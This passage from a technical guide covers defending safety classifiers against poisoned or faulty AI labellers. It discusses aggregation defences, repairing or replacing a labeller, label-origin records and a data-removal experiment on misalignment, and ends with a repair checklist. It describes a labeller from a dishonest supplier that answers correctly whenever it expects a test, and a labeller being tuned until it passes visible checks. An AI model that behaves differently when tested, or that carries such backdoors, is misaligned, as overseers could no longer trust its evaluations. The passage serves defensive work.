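| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
| Handwritten digits | labels only | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors that need poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room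 for improvement.

The vote gives little protection when the same labeller labelled every group. If the developer splits the 100,000 messages into 51 groups, each gets about nine wrong labels and one correct label for harmful messages on the subject. All 51 classifiers learn the same blind spot and vote "harmless". The formula measures only how stable a prediction is, so it guarantees that up to 25 changes cannot alter this wrong answer. A guarantee against 450 wrong labels would take more than 900 groups, each with about 11 harmful messages to learn from.

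Voting works better when the data is grouped by labeller. If there are three labellers and a separate classifier is trained on each one's labels, a faulty labeller affects only one of the three votes. The other two classifiers can outvote it if their labellers do not share the blind spot and have labelled enough messages on the subject.

### Repairing the labeller

How to repair the labeller depends on what caused its errors. If nobody caused them deliberately, new instructions may be enough. In the TikTok study, for example, asking two narrower questions nearly closed one of the gaps. If somebody altered the weights, the developer should restore a trusted copy. If the labeller learned the error from poisoned data, correcting its training labels and retraining it may work, as with a faulty student. If the supplier was dishonest, replacing the labeller is the only safe choice, because the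 supplier could answer correctly whenever it expects a test.

A replacement labeller should not come from the same checkpoint as the old one unless tests have shown that the checkpoint is sound. The developer should also test the new version on other subjects, since changing its instructions can remove one systematic error and introduce another.

The next step is to relabel everything the faulty version labelled in the affected slice, including messages whose labels seem correct. People, an independent labeller, or the repaired labeller once it has passed its tests should do this. Any other student trained on the faulty version's labels needs its own test on the slice. If a student has labelled or filtered data, the models trained on that data need testing too.

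### Records of origin and protected reference labels

This search and the attribution totals need the same record of each label's origin: the labeller's version, the date and the instructions. When a reviewer changes a label, the record should keep the old label and identify the reviewer.

Rosser and Lee's experiments show how useful such records can be. In a test with a known answer, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained, choosing the examples in a different way each time.

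| How they chose the examples to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Judgement of a language model | 5,837 | 0% |
| Record of each example's source | 6,000 | 0% |

The record identified every bad example without any scoring, but this was an easy case because everything from one source was bad. A labeller with a blind spot is usually right elsewhere, so the developer should combine the record with the slice. In the example with three labellers, discarding all of labeller A's work would have removed 450 wrong labels and 29,550 correct ones.

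The developer should keep the correct labels for the reference messages in a separate system, out of reach of the labeller and of anyone who tunes or supplies it. If those people can see the reference messages, they can adjust the labeller until it passes, and the blind spot may remain on similar messages. The developer should also mix the reference messages, unmarked, into ordinary batches so that the labeller cannot treat them differently. The final test should not include messages used to find the fault or choose new instructions.

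### Checklist for declaring the repair done

1. **Recall on the slice.** On fresh reference messages, the student finds about the same share of harmful messages in the slice as elsewhere. With 100 harmful messages, a measured recall of 95% is compatible with a true recall of roughly 89% to 98%.
2. **False alarms.** The student does not flag more harmless messages on the subject than before, beyond a small increase that the developer has decided to accept.
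3. **Margin.** Its probabilities for harmful slice messages are well above the cut-off, and the result holds for several random seeds.
4. **Other errors.** Accuracy elsewhere has not fallen. If there was a trigger, neither the trigger nor variations on it produce any wrong answer, including new ones.
5. **Cause.** Correcting the suspect labels helped more than the same treatment of random labels from the slice.
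6. **Labeller.** The repaired or replaced labeller passes its own test on fresh messages from the slice and from other subjects.
7. **Old labels.** Somebody has relabelled or removed everything the faulty version marked in the slice, and the records show it.
8. **Other models.** The developer has tested every other student trained on that version's labels, and any models trained on those students' outputs.
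9. **Next change.** Somebody is responsible for repeating the slice test whenever the labeller's version or instructions change, using reference messages that the labeller has not seen.
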